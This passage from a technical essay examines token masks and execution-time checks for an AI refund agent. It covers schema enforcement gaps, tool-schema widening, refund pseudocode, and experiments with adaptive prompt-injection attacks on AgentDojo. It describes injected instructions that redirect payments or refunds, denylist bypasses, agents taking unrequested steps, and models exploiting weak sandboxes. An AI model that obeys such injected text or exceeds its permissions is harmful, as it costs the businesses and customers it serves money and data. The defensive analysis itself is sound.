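| Keyword | What it limits | OpenAI | OpenAI, fine-tuned models | Anthropic |
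|---|---|---|---|---|
| `minimum`, `maximum` | Size of a number | Enforced | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| `multipleOf` | Steps between numbers | Enforced | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| `pattern` | Text, by regular expression | Enforced | Unsupported | Enforced if simple |
| `minLength`, `maxLength` | Length of a text | Not listed as supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| `minItems`, `maxItems` | Length of a list | Enforced | Unsupported | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 |
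| `enum` | Values, to a fixed list | Enforced | Enforced | Enforced except for capital letters |

If a developer sends Anthropic a raw schema that contains `maximum`, the request fails with an error. That is the safe outcome, because the developer learns about the gap before the agent refunds anything.

Most of Anthropic's client-side helpers avoid the error. They delete the keyword, add `{maximum: 500}` to the field's description, and send a schema that allows any whole number, so the limit is only advice to the model. Some helpers then run a check in the developer's own code that compares the finished response with the original schema. That check, rather than the mask, enforces the $500 limit.

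A developer can omit that comparison without noticing. Anthropic's function `transform_schema()` returns the simplified schema and leaves checking the limit to the developer. If the developer adds no check, the limit remains only in the description, which is little better than the "please don't approve refunds over $500" that Louf wanted to replace. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* also tells developers there is "No need to validate and retry tool calls". That advice is reasonable for types, such as getting the number 2 instead of the text "2", but a developer who follows it for amounts would omit the only check that enforces the limit.

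The shop could work around the missing keyword by listing every allowed value in an `enum`, as Anthropic does in an example that lists the integers 1 to 10 for the number of passengers on a flight booking. Whole-dollar refunds from 0 to 500 would need 501 entries. If refunds can include cents, the list needs 50,001 entries, which might exceed Anthropic's limits on grammar size and is far more than the 1,000 values OpenAI allows. The shop could instead have the model write the amount as text that matches a `pattern`, and let the executor convert it to a number.

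Even with an `enum`, Anthropic does not guarantee that the output will match the listed capitalization. The model can produce "Conversation Topic 3" when the list has "Conversation topic 3", and the response still completes normally, with no error. This doesn't affect the shop's order numbers if the executor ignores case, but it would matter if two discount codes differed only in capitalization. Anthropic advises developers to avoid lists with values that differ only in this way.

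The benchmark JSONSchemaBench (2025) called an engine under-constrained if it accepted a schema and then allowed outputs that the schema forbids. In the terms used earlier, such an engine is unsound. Rejecting the schema, as Anthropic does with `maximum`, avoids this problem. Databricks' *Structured outputs* says that the company's model services do not enforce limits on length or size, including `maxLength`. This gap is easier to miss than a rejected schema, and it means a 200-character limit on the refund agent's `note` would have no effect there.

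OpenAI and Anthropic also don't guarantee that a response will match the schema if it ends early. An output that reaches the token limit may be incomplete, and a model that refuses for safety reasons may answer outside the schema. OpenAI reports a refusal in a separate field. Anthropic reports it as the reason the model stopped, but the response still has a success status code, so a program that checks only the status code will treat a refusal as a finished answer. Usually the program then fails to parse the text and takes no action.

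Some schemas are too complex to mask. Anthropic limits each request to 20 strict tools, with a total of 24 optional fields across them, because each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar. Its first suggestion for developers who hit these limits is to make only the critical tools strict. An agent with 30 tools would have at least ten without a mask, and the developer would have to judge correctly which ones are critical.

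### Crashes are not the same as gaps

An engine can fail by stopping or by letting forbidden text through. Published security advisories for two widely used projects, vLLM and XGrammar, describe the first kind of failure:

- In September 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-58446* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reported that XGrammar 0.1.23 processed grammars of more than 100,000 characters so slowly that an attacker could use them to stall a provider's service.
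- In March 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-25048* (2026) reported that deeply nested grammars crashed versions of XGrammar before 0.1.32.
- In July 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-55574* (2026) reported that vLLM passed users' regular expressions to two engines, XGrammar and Outlines, with no time limit on compiling them.
- In August 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-73556* (2026) reported the same flaw in a third engine, which the earlier fix had missed.

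According to its severity score, the July flaw has a high effect on availability and none on confidentiality or integrity. An attacker could use it to stop the server from answering, but the advisory doesn't suggest that anyone could use it to get a $900 refund past a $500 mask.

These advisories matter most for servers that accept grammars from many customers. The refund agent's schema comes from the shop, so someone writing to the agent can't submit a hostile regular expression. The shop could still cause the slowdown by accident. An `enum` with about 10,000 order numbers like A-1042 would reach 100,000 characters, and a mask for an employee who handles every order might need far more order numbers.

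The lack of advisories about missing enforcement is weak evidence that engines enforce everything they should, because developers who see masks as a way to get valid JSON may file schema violations as ordinary bugs. Such errors occur even in careful work. Bhat and colleagues found one in a published algorithm through their machine-checked proof.

People working around a crash may also remove the mask. In *tool_choice*, a bug report on Hugging Face, a user describes masked tool calls that crashed or hung when the model GLM-5.2 ran on vLLM 0.24.0. With four tools and no token limit, the request looped until the client timed out. The user suspected that the grammar blocked a special token the model would otherwise have written, probably one related to its reasoning. Forcing a particular function avoided the problem and kept the mask. Letting the model choose its tools automatically also worked,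 but it may remove the mask.

### Tool calls without a mask

In vLLM, whether a tool call has a mask depends largely on a setting called `tool_choice`. According to vLLM's *Tool Calling*, the server always masks the arguments if the developer names one function, or chooses "required", which makes the model call at least one tool. Neither setting suits the refund agent, since many customers only want an answer. The natural choice is "auto", which lets the model decide whether to call a tool. In this mode, vLLM masks the arguments only when three conditions hold:

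- At least one tool in the request has the setting `strict: true`.
- The server's global switch for strict tool calling is on, as it is by default.
- The parser chosen for the model supports structural tags, which tell the engine where a tool call begins.

Otherwise the model writes freely, and vLLM searches the text for tool calls afterwards. The vLLM project warns that these calls may occasionally violate the schema. Most will follow it, so ordinary use may never reveal that the mask is missing.

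Masking in "auto" mode is recent. According to a 2025 answer on vLLM's forum, in *Is guided decoding used during automatic function calling?*, vLLM relied on the model's own output in this mode at the time. Ubicloud, a cloud company, maintained a modified copy of vLLM to get calls that followed the schema from Kimi and DeepSeek models, and in *Fixing Tool-Call Accuracy in vLLM* it welcomed the constrained decoding in version 0.31. But developers have to enable this feature by adding `strict: true`. Until they do, an application written for an older version will keep working after an upgrade, but without a mask.

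OpenAI's two main interfaces have different defaults. In the older one, Chat Completions, tool calls are not strict unless the developer requests it. In the newer one, Responses, a request that doesn't mention `strict` gets strict mode if OpenAI can adapt the schema, and best-effort calls if it can't. Suppose the shop's developer relies on this default and later tries to tighten the rule by adding a keyword that OpenAI can't adapt. The whole call then loses its mask, and the only sign is the value `strict: false` in the response. If the request had set `strict: true`, OpenAI would have rejected it with an explanation.

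The mask can also be missing when a fine-tuned model makes several calls in one turn, because OpenAI turns strict mode off for those calls. For example, a customer who asks for refunds on two orders in one message could cause the agent to write both calls without a mask. The developer can prevent this by allowing only one call per turn.

Defaults can also differ between versions of the same software. NVIDIA's *Structural tag*, a page in the documentation for the inference framework Dynamo, lists masking for tool calls as on by default. Another version of the page lists it as off by default and gives the flag a different name. A team that relies on the default could gain or lose masking by changing versions.

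Some tools don't accept masks. For example, Anthropic rejects `strict: true` on its toolsets for operating a computer or a web browser. If the shop let the agent issue refunds by filling in a form on an internal website, the agent would type the amount into the page as text, and the `refund` tool's schema would not constrain it.

### Reasoning text and fallbacks

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and servers often leave this part unmasked so that the model can reason in ordinary language. SGLang, another inference server, can suspend the grammar during reasoning and apply it again after a marker that ends the reasoning. vLLM 0.13.0 leaves reasoning text unmasked by default, according to its *structured outputs* documentation.

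Leaving the reasoning unmasked is harmless as long as nothing acts on it. A model may consider a $900 refund in its reasoning and then write a valid call for $120. Security depends on two programs identifying the same end point for the reasoning. If the mask engine waits for an end marker that the model never writes, it could leave the whole response unmasked.

The program that extracts tool calls also has to ignore the model's reasoning. vLLM's parser for Salesforce's xLAM models accepts tool calls in several formats, including a list of calls inside the tags that mark the model's thinking. If a server lifted the mask inside those tags and then passed the same text to this parser, it could run a call that the mask had never restricted. This would require an unusual combination of settings, and a server that removed the reasoning before looking for calls would avoid the problem. A shop that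 runs its own model should test the settings it uses together.

The same version of vLLM can also switch to a different engine after an error, unless the operator disables this. The second engine may enforce different schema keywords. If the shop tested its schema only on XGrammar, the tests provide little evidence of what happens after a switch. For a tool that moves money, disabling the fallback and letting the request fail is safer.

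### A correct mask for the wrong rule

Even if the engine and settings are right, the rule may be wrong from the start, like the pattern that permitted $999. A correct rule can also become wrong when someone changes the tool it describes.

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) studies updates to tools on MCP servers. Its first example is Desktop Commander, a server that lets an agent run commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, its command tool accepted a command and a time limit, and rejected any other field. Version 0.1.35 added `shell`, a text field that selects the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, so the update was compatible by the usual standard. But a user who had approved the tool for one interpreter had now, in effect, approved it for all of them.

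The refund tool could change in the same way if the payment company adds an optional field, `destination_account`, for customers whose cards have expired. Old refund calls remain valid. If the server compiles its mask from the latest schema, the new mask correctly allows the new field. An attacker can then use a prompt injection to choose where the money goes, although the shop's $500 limit still works.

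The researchers examined 604 releases of 39 public servers and found 580 compatible changes to tools' schemas. Of these, 412 allowed a new value or field. Many were harmless, such as a new option for the number of search results, so two of the researchers separately judged which arguments carried authority, meaning that they could change what the tool acts on, where data goes, whose account it uses or how a command runs. A third settled their disagreements. At least 76 of the compatible changes added or widened such an argument.

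The sample consisted of official servers and popular packages, so the figures don't show how common the problem is elsewhere. An automatic labeller flagged 84 changes as risky, and 62 of them came from two servers. One of those servers had added two arguments for local file paths to 37 tools.

A strict mask does help with one kind of widening, which is opening an object to fields that the schema doesn't name. This was among the reasons for 129 of the 412 changes. OpenAI and Anthropic both require strict schemas to forbid unnamed fields, so a model under their masks couldn't write any. That requirement doesn't help with a named field such as `shell`.

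Ameur and colleagues also looked at whether eight MCP clients and scanners would ask the user to re-approve a tool after it had been widened. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine did so, and the documentation for the other two didn't mention it. One scanner compared only the tool's description, so it missed a change to the schema.

Their proposed rule keeps an approval only if the new schema allows no new value for any argument that might carry authority, which by default means every argument. The software compares the old and new schemas, and asks the user for approval again if it finds a widening or can't decide. The comparison has to consider what happens when a field is missing. Suppose the refund tool has a `method` field that defaults to the original card, and an update deletes the field. The tool now accepts fewer arguments, but the payment server can choose the method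 itself. In a test with 600 generated changes, the researchers' earlier version of the software missed 24 similar deletions and three other widenings. After a fix, it missed none in that test or in a second one.

On the real servers, the rule would have required 645 new approvals of existing tools over 21 months. Requiring approval after every schema change would have raised that to 1,197, and including description changes would have raised it to 2,004. The extra approvals give some protection, because a developer may change a tool's behaviour while editing only its description. No rule based on schemas can detect a change in behaviour when the schema and description stay the same. If the payment company started reading `amount` in dollars instead of cents, a maximum of 50,000 would change from $500 to $50,000 with no change to the schema.

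These examples involve careless authors, but a hostile author can use the grammar to steer the model's output. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Grammar Guides the Attack* that grammars from untrusted parties are therefore an attack surface.

### What a review would catch

Louf's point that a security team can inspect a grammar is a fair reply to many of the problems with the rule itself. A reviewer who sees `destination_account` appear in a new version can ask why, and nobody can review a model's weights in that way. OpenAI suggests automated checks that flag any edit to a schema or to the matching data types in the program. But a review of the grammar covers only some of the failures:

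| Failure | Would reviewing the grammar reveal it? | What else could reveal or prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern that permits $999 | Yes | Tests with amounts just inside and outside the limit |
| A tool update that adds an argument | Yes, if someone compares versions before using the new one | Keeping the old version until a person approves the new one |
| A client library that deletes `maximum` | Only in the schema the library sends, not in the original | Logging the schema as sent |
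| A tool call with no mask | No | Setting `strict` explicitly and checking the server's settings |
| An engine that ignores part of the rule | No | Tests on the engine the shop actually uses |
| A tool that changes behaviour under the same schema | No | Tests of the tool itself |

A review also depends on the reviewer's attention. Ameur and colleagues concede that even 645 questions "still invite rubber-stamping", and they didn't measure how many of those questions users would find unnecessary.

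The shop can test the engine most easily when it runs its own server. It can feed forbidden calls, such as a refund of $501, directly to the engine and confirm that the engine rejects them, without involving a model. It should repeat these tests after every upgrade and for every engine that the server might fall back to. With a rented model, the shop can only ask the model to write a forbidden call and check the result. A refund of $501 would prove that the mask is missing or incomplete, but a refund of $500 would prove much less, because the model may have followed the description rather than been stopped by the mask.

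## What must a check at execution do?

A misread call, a missing mask and an outdated list of orders all cause harm at the same point, when the executor pays out money. A check there can catch all three, and the principles for designing one are about fifty years old.

### Requirements from two old papers

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) list eight design principles for protecting data on a shared computer. The most important for the refund check is complete mediation: the system must check every access to every object for authority. This is close to Anderson's demand that the system always invoke the monitor, but more detailed. It applies during startup, crash recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it requires a reliable way to identify the source of every request. They also advise scepticism about any design that saves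 time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

Actions at startup are easy to overlook. Rashidi describes a flaw, since fixed, in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Older versions asked users whether they trusted a project but could run the project's code before they answered. The shop would make the same mistake if an overnight job that retries failed refunds paid customers directly instead of going through the check.

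Three more of the principles matter here:

- Fail-safe defaults: the system should refuse unless it finds a reason to allow. An error in a rule that grants access tends to cause a wrongful refusal, which somebody soon reports. An error in a rule that excludes access lets something through, and normal use may never reveal it.
- Least privilege: each program should have only the privileges its job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake, and it leaves fewer programs to investigate after a misuse.
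- Separation of privilege: where feasible, an action should need two keys that different parties hold, so that deceiving one of them isn't enough. A shop could require an employee's approval for its largest refunds.

A token mask can create false confidence in the system as a whole. The same text warns that concentrating on protection mechanisms, "especially those logically impossible to defeat", carries this risk.

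In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark discuss where a check belongs. Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. A disk may misread the file, a program may garble it, the network may lose part of it, or either computer may crash. A perfectly reliable network would remove only one of these threats. The application would still have to read the copy back from the second disk and compare its checksum, a short number calculated from the contents, with the original's. That comparison also catches the network's errors.

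"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network at M.I.T. that tested a checksum each time data travelled between two gateways. Programmers therefore assumed that transmission was reliable. But the checksum didn't protect data inside a gateway, and one gateway swapped two bytes about once per million while copying data between its own buffers. This corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to repair them by hand from old listings. A mask similarly protects a refund call only while the model is generating it, not between generation and execution.

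Saltzer and colleagues justify checks at lower levels as a way to improve performance, since the final comparison already ensures correctness. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file of 100 messages arrives complete only about 37% of the time, so making the network more reliable saves many retries. A mask similarly reduces the number of malformed calls that reach the executor, but the shop still needs the final check.

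Together, the two papers imply five requirements for the refund check:

1. It runs in the service that pays the refund, after the last program that could change the call.
2. Every refund goes through it, including those from employees and scheduled jobs.
3. It tests the same values that the payment will use, which means parsing the call once.
4. It looks up the current facts instead of relying on an earlier answer.
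5. It refuses unless every test succeeds, so a failed lookup also means no refund.

### The refund check in pseudocode

For the refund agent, the check could look like this:

```
refund(raw_call, session):
    call = parse_once(raw_call)
    require call.amount is a whole number from 1 to 500
    customer = logged_in_customer(session)

    begin transaction
        lock the customer's account row
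        order = look up call.order_id
        require order exists and order.owner = customer
        require no refund is on record for order
        require refunds_today(customer) + call.amount <= 500
        record the refund as "pending"
    commit

    pay the refund, using its record number as the key
```

The customer's identity comes from the login session, not from the call. If a requirement fails or an error occurs before the commit, the database cancels the transaction and the shop pays nothing. The code does not test the `note`, because inspecting a finished note cannot prove that it leaks nothing.

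A transaction is a group of database operations that takes effect completely or not at all. The lock makes any other refund for the same customer wait until the transaction has finished. For the customer who has already received $300 today and writes by chat and email, suppose the chat agent's refund of $120 gets the lock first. It brings the total to $420 and commits. The email agent's refund of $150 would then raise the total from $420 to $570, so the check refuses it. If the email agent gets the lock first, its refund succeeds and the chat agent's fails.

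The double refund for A-1042 fails in the same way. When the agent's call reaches the check, the employee's refund is already on record. If both calls arrive together, one has to wait for the other, provided the employee's software calls the same function.

This closes the time-of-check gap for facts in the shop's own database. With the lock, nobody can add a refund for this customer between the test and the write, so the facts the check tested are still true when it records the refund.

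Without the lock, under the default settings of many databases, two transactions can both read a total of $300 and both record a refund, because neither changes a row that the other is changing. The shop can also guard against duplicates by making the order number unique in the refunds table. The database will then reject a second refund for an order even if a programmer forgets to test for one.

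### Paying outside the database

The bank's system isn't part of the transaction. If, for instance, a customer has disputed the original charge and the card issuer has returned the money without the shop knowing yet, the check would find no earlier refund and approve a second payment.

A crash can also leave the shop unsure whether the bank has paid. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that records every step of an agent's work before carrying it out. But taking an action and recording its result are still separate operations. If the system crashes between them, it has to find out what happened or retry in a way that can't repeat the effect.

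To retry a refund safely, the shop needs an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same on every attempt. The pseudocode uses the refund's record number. A bank that supports such keys recognises the repeat and doesn't pay again. Saltzer and colleagues explain that the network can't do this because it handles an application's repeated request as a new message. They also argue that a delivery receipt isn't much use to an application, which needs the program responsible for the action to report whether it was done.

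Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) specify a stricter protocol in *PACE*. The system saves a record to permanent storage before it sends anything. If no answer arrives, it marks the outcome as unknown and looks up the real state before any later step relies on it. Each approval works only once. They did not test the protocol, and they note that it can't guarantee that an action happens exactly once without support from the receiving system.

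### Forms of execution check

The pseudocode combines several kinds of check, and a shop can add others around it. The simplest is argument validation, such as testing that the amount is at most $500. It repeats the mask's rule in ordinary code and applies to every call, whoever wrote it. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes a monitor called ARM that also takes a fingerprint of each tool's schema at first use and refuses later calls if the schema has changed. If the shop kept such fingerprints between sessions, adding a field like `destination_account` would block refunds until somebody reviewed the change.

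Capability tokens carry permissions and are unrelated to the tokens a model writes. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use a particular object. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that issues capability tokens at the start of a session and limits how long and how often the agent can use them. After a customer logs in, the shop's server could issue one that permits a single refund on that customer's orders within ten minutes. The executor's software should attach it to the call, because if it appeared in the model's context, the model could copy it into a `note`.

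L3M builds capabilities into the programming language. Every operation that touches a file, the network or another process takes a capability as an argument, and code that forges one doesn't compile. A capability for the network lists the hosts that the agent may contact. An injected instruction can make the model request another host, but it can't add that host to the list. When an agent creates a helper, the helper's permissions can't exceed the agent's. Eisenach and colleagues have a computer-checked proof of this.

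A capability carries the result of an earlier authority check, and under the principle of complete mediation such remembered results are suspect. A short lifetime limits how outdated the result can be, but the executor still has to consult the ledger to find out whether someone refunded the order a minute ago.

Provenance checks test where an argument came from. PACE intercepts each call just before it runs and stores a copy of the arguments that nobody can change. It compares each argument with a record of the values the agent has handled and their sources. It also works out what the call would do and compares this with the permissions in the user's authenticated request. Text from web pages, tools or the model itself can't add to those permissions.

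For example, a customer might ask for a refund on order B-2077 and attach an email containing a hidden instruction to refund A-1042. Both orders belong to the customer, so the ownership test would allow either refund. A provenance check can refuse A-1042 because the number came from the attachment. The ownership test is still needed, because a provenance check would accept a stranger's order number if the customer typed it in their request.

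Tracking influence can also block a great deal of honest work. In one experiment, Li and colleagues switched the parts of PACE on and off. These are the results for one open model on AgentDojo, a set of tasks that tests agents under prompt injection:

| Parts of PACE switched on | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Tracking of influence only | 0% | 13.6% |
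| Comparison of effects with permissions only | 0% | 64.6% |

The comparison with permissions stopped the same share of attacks with much smaller drawbacks. PACE also misses some influence because it recognises exact copies of protected text and common encodings of them, but not paraphrases, translations or short fragments. It can also wrongly detect influence when short, common values match harmless text by coincidence.

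Database permissions make the refund function hard to bypass. The shop can give the agent's software an account that may call the function but may not write to the refunds table. *Basic Principles of Information Protection* calls this arrangement a protected subsystem, in which only the subsystem's own programs can reach the data directly and everyone else has to use specified entry points. The key to the payment company's service belongs inside the subsystem too. If the agent's server had a copy, code running on it could pay a customer without any check.

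Read permissions also matter, because they can keep other customers' records away from the model and so out of the `note`. Under a related rule in L3M, a process that can read private data should not also be able to send it out.

An operating-system sandbox is most useful when the agent writes scripts. The shop could run each script in a sandbox whose only network connection leads to the refund function, so every refund the script attempts would go through the check. The sandbox can't enforce the refund rules itself, because it doesn't distinguish a $50 refund from a $5,000 one. Sandboxes can also fail. Many agent sandboxes rely on software called runc, and Rashidi cites a flaw in it that let a program escape to the host computer's files. In a separate benchmark with deliberately weakened containers, capable models found and exploited the weaknesses.

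### Which layer can enforce which rule

The first five rows below are the shop's own rules. The others are the wider classes of rule that cause trouble for a mask.

| Rule | Can a mask enforce it? | What else can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| A refund is at most $500 | Yes | Argument validation |
| The order belongs to the customer | Only with a correct list for each request | A lookup in the order database |
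| The shop has not refunded the order before | Only as of the moment the server built the mask | A test and a write in one transaction |
| A customer gets at most $500 per day | Only if the ledger reserves the money first | A test and a write under a lock |
| The note reveals no other customer's data | Only by forcing a fixed sentence | Read permissions, or a note that software writes |
| Finished text is easy to check, but looking ahead is impossible | No | Validation of the finished call |
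| A script never does something forbidden | Only in a restricted language | A check on each action as the script runs, plus a sandbox |
| Something must eventually happen | No | A scheduled job or an employee |
| Secret data has no effect on what outsiders observe | Only by leaving the model no visible choice | Read permissions; provenance checks catch some copies |
| A fact must still hold when the action takes effect | No | A transaction, if the shop's database holds the fact |
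| A value is true, or is what the customer meant | No | A person, or less reliably a model |

Checks at execution cover most of the rows where a mask falls short, apart from duties and questions of truth or intent.

### Matching command strings

A check at execution can still test the wrong thing. Many agents that write shell commands have a denylist, a list of forbidden commands that software compares with each command's text before running it. Rashidi describes the ShellSieve study, in which a language model proposed ways to bypass 1,709 denylists from GitHub and software tested the bypasses in a sandbox. Depending on the kind of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile.

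A check that compares a command's characters has the same weakness as a text grammar, because the shell interprets the command afterward. A denylist may forbid `rm`, which deletes files, but miss `find . -delete`, which also deletes them. It also breaks the principle of fail-safe defaults, since it allows whatever its author didn't think of. An allowlist is better in that respect, but the shell may still interpret an allowed command differently from the check.

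Controlling the effect is more reliable. If a sandbox makes the files read-only, the agent can't delete them, however it spells the command. ceLLMate, another system in Rashidi's survey, does something similar for agents that operate a web browser. It inspects the requests that the browser sends rather than individual clicks, because any change to a site's data has to be sent in a request. This would suit a shop whose agent issues refunds through a form on an internal website.

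### What a refusal can reveal

Chinaei shows that a refusal can itself leak information, and calls this causality laundering. An attacker's hidden instruction tells an agent to read a protected file. The system refuses with the error "permission denied" rather than "file not found", which reveals that the file exists. The agent then puts that fact in an email to the attacker. Blocking the read and allowing the email each look right in isolation, since the email contains no data from the file. An attacker can also send many such requests and learn from the pattern of refusals.

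The refund agent could leak in the same way. Suppose an attacker has the agent try one order number after another. If the check returns "belongs to another customer" for some and "no such order" for others, the attacker learns which orders exist. The pseudocode therefore tests existence and ownership in a single step, and it should return the same message for both failures. It should also test ownership before it looks for earlier refunds, because otherwise a stranger could find out which orders the shop had refunded.

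ARM deals with this by recording each refusal and blocking the agent's next tool call. The rule has to be this crude because software can't tell from outside whether the refusal influenced that call. In one of three hand-made attack scenarios, ARM blocked the email while a simpler monitor let it through. But the rule would also block an agent retrying with the right order number after mistyping it. Taken literally, the published algorithm would then count the blocked retry as a new refusal and block the following call too. Chinaei acknowledges that the rule causes false alarms and misses attackers who wait before using what they learned.

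For the shop, uniform answers and a limit on failed attempts are probably more practical. Neither these measures nor PACE removes the leak entirely. Li and colleagues say that a visible refusal can still carry information under PACE. L3M avoids some refusals by hiding tools the model isn't allowed to use.

### Effects that nobody can undo

Some systems try to repair damage after an attack. SAFEHARNESS saves the agent's state at intervals and returns to an earlier copy when it detects an attack. L3M saves the old contents of a file before the agent changes it. These methods work for files on the system's own computers, but they can't take back a message or payment that has already gone out, so the check has to run before a refund is sent.

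The shop can make some mistakes reversible by waiting. If it pays pending refunds once an hour, a monitor that detects something odd has up to an hour to cancel them. However, honest customers wait longer for their money.

By default, L3M lets an agent act without review if the system can undo the action or if a person has limited the action's reach in advance. The refund agent could therefore pay small refunds by itself, because the shop has capped the amounts. A hijacked agent can still do damage within its permissions, as Eisenach and colleagues admit. An attacker who controls the refund agent could take up to $500 a day from the shop through each customer account they hold, unless the shop also limits total refunds across all customers.

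The `note` field raises a similar problem, because a note can pass every format check and still contain an insult or a link to a fraudulent website. ARM limits fields with names like `note` to 100 characters and searches them for passwords and keys. That limit leaves room for a fraudulent link but may be too short for a proper apology to a customer. If the shop doesn't need personal notes, it can let the agent choose from three or four standard sentences.

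### Fixed rules and model judgement

Fixed rules determine whether an action is permitted, but a permitted action may still be one that nobody asked for. Rashidi reports a benchmark of harmless tasks in which agents sometimes took steps beyond the request. When the researchers removed the sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do, Claude Code's rate of such steps rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. A permission check wouldn't flag these steps, because each one was permitted. One option is to have a second model judge whether a call matches the request.

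Eisele (2026), in *LangChain4j Decision Models*, tested such checks on simulated refunds. Java code checked the schema and the order's owner, and a small model running on a laptop scored how well the proposed call matched the customer's words. The program accepted scores of 0.90 or more. In one test, the request was to refund exactly 19 cents for order 4712, but the proposed call was for 1,900 cents. The model scored the call 0.936, so the program accepted a refund of €19 instead of €0.19.

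This was a single case with an experimental model, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen, and a larger model might well have noticed this one. But a score is an estimate, and no threshold can make it a guarantee. The fixed rules didn't help either, because the program's limit for automatic refunds was 10,000 cents. A mask with the same limit would also have allowed 1,900. Asking the customer to confirm the amount doesn't protect against an excessive refund, since a customer who stands to gain €18.81 has little reason to object.

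Designers disagree about how much to rely on such a judge. Chinaei keeps language models out of ARM's decisions, because a model that checks for attacks can be compromised by the same attack. Lin and colleagues' system first tests whether the agent has permission, then scores the risk with fixed rules. It approves low-risk calls, blocks high-risk ones and sends only those in between to a judge model. In L3M, a reviewing model can send a call back to the agent or on to a person, and the system treats an unreadable verdict as unsafe. Eisenach and colleagues describe this review as "defence in depth, not a boundary", and say that the reviewer may not be told where a value came from.

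A judge model does the least harm when it can only add refusals. If a refund must pass both the fixed rules and the judge, a wrong approval like Eisele's leaves the shop no worse off than it would be without the judge. But if a high score from the judge can override a fixed rule, an attacker only has to obtain that score.

The shop can often avoid having the model supply an amount. If a refund always covers the full price of an order, the shop can drop `amount` from the tool's schema and have the executor read the price from the order database. The model would then choose only the order and could no longer confuse cents with euros.

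## What have experiments shown about masks and execution checks?

Most experiments on masks and execution checks use fixed attacks, which don't adjust to the defence. One exception is *Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026), which presents and tests CoDA, software that enforces a policy while a diffusion language model is still writing. Diffusion language models refine a whole text at once instead of writing it from left to right.

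### A mask for text the model can revise

A diffusion language model starts with a sequence of noise. At each step it predicts probabilities for the token at every position and uses them to produce a slightly less noisy sequence. The researchers used two such models. LLaDA-2 Mini starts with blanks and normally keeps each token it fills in, while DiffusionGemma starts with random tokens and can change any of them repeatedly.

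CoDA acts between the prediction and the update:

1. It takes the most likely token at each position to form a provisional text.
2. It finds the tool names and sensitive arguments in that text, such as the recipient of a payment.
3. In those places, it replaces the model's prediction with the closest one that the policy allows. It leaves the other predictions alone.
4. The model updates the sequence from the corrected predictions, and the cycle repeats.

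"Closest" refers to Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. At a single position, the result matches that of an ordinary token mask. For values that span several tokens, CoDA uses a prefix tree, like the one for the shop's order numbers. Because the model can fill in positions in any order, a token near the end of a name can also restrict the tokens before it.

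Correcting a tool name can leave behind arguments that the model wrote for the old tool. CoDA turns those arguments back into noise so that the model writes them again. A left-to-right mask can't change text that the model has already written unless the decoder can backtrack.

### Attack success depends on the policy

The researchers tested CoDA on AgentDojo, which Li and colleagues also used to test PACE. The benchmark has tasks in four settings, Banking, Slack, Travel and Workspace. The attacker's instruction appears in a tool's result, and the benchmark records whether the agent completes the user's task and whether the attacker succeeds. In one task, the user asks the agent to read a file and update an address, but the file also contains an instruction to redirect a recurring payment. Without CoDA, DiffusionGemma updated the address and redirected the payment, while with CoDA it only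 updated the address.

Each task had its own policy listing the allowed tools and the constraints to apply. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash or Claude Opus 5 wrote some of the policies. These models were given the user's request and the tool descriptions but no tool results, so an injection couldn't influence the policies. For comparison, the researchers revised model-written drafts over several rounds with human checking. They treat these human-checked policies as an upper limit on quality, partly because they refined some of them after test runs.

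Their adaptive attacker could make up to 100 attempts in each scenario. After each attempt, a model generated an explanation of why the attack had failed, and the search then rewrote the most promising versions. The attacker had access to the agent's actions but not to the policy. By default, the search ended after six generations of about eight candidates, so it may often have stopped well short of 100 attempts.

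These are the attack success rates for DiffusionGemma:

| Setting | No defence, fixed attack | No defence, adaptive attack | CoDA, human-checked policy, adaptive attack | CoDA, model-written policies, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 7.5% | 77.8% | 0% | 9.0% to 12.5% |
| Slack | 5.3% | 95.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Travel | 0% | 74.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Workspace | 0.2% | 28.6% | 0% | 0% |

Fixed attacks alone would have made the undefended travel agent look perfectly safe. LLaDA-2 Mini, which the researchers tested on a quarter of the scenarios, also had no breaches under the human-checked policies. Under the model-written policies, attackers succeeded in 8% to 14% of Banking scenarios and up to 3.7% of Slack scenarios.

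If CoDA works as designed, an attacker can only steer the agent among actions that the policy allows. The zeros therefore show that the human-checked policies excluded every attack goal in the benchmark and that the software enforced them. The Banking breaches came from gaps in the policies. A separate guardrail that used a model to recognise injections let through 6.3% of Banking attacks, fewer than CoDA did with any of the three model-written policies. The differences are small, but they suggest that enforcement in the decoder is not always safer than a probabilistic filter.

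CoDA's handling of missing values may have contributed to the breaches under model-written policies, all of which happened in Banking and Slack. There, if the software can't work out which values the user has authorised for an argument, it leaves that argument unconstrained, whereas in Travel and Workspace it withholds the action until it finds an authorised value. The pattern could be a coincidence, since the human-checked policies worked under the same rule, but leaving the argument unconstrained is the opposite of a fail-safe default.

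The constraints also prevented some legitimate work. Under fixed attacks, the human-checked policies reduced the share of completed Banking tasks from 57.9% to 44.6%, with smaller losses in Slack and Workspace. In Travel, the share rose from 67.9% to 74.7%. Under adaptive attacks, the gain in Travel was much larger, from 25.2% to 68.8%, probably because the undefended agent so often did the attacker's work instead.

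### The same policy at the last step

Cardei and colleagues also tried applying the human-checked policies only at the final refinement step. Under adaptive attacks, DiffusionGemma completed far fewer tasks:

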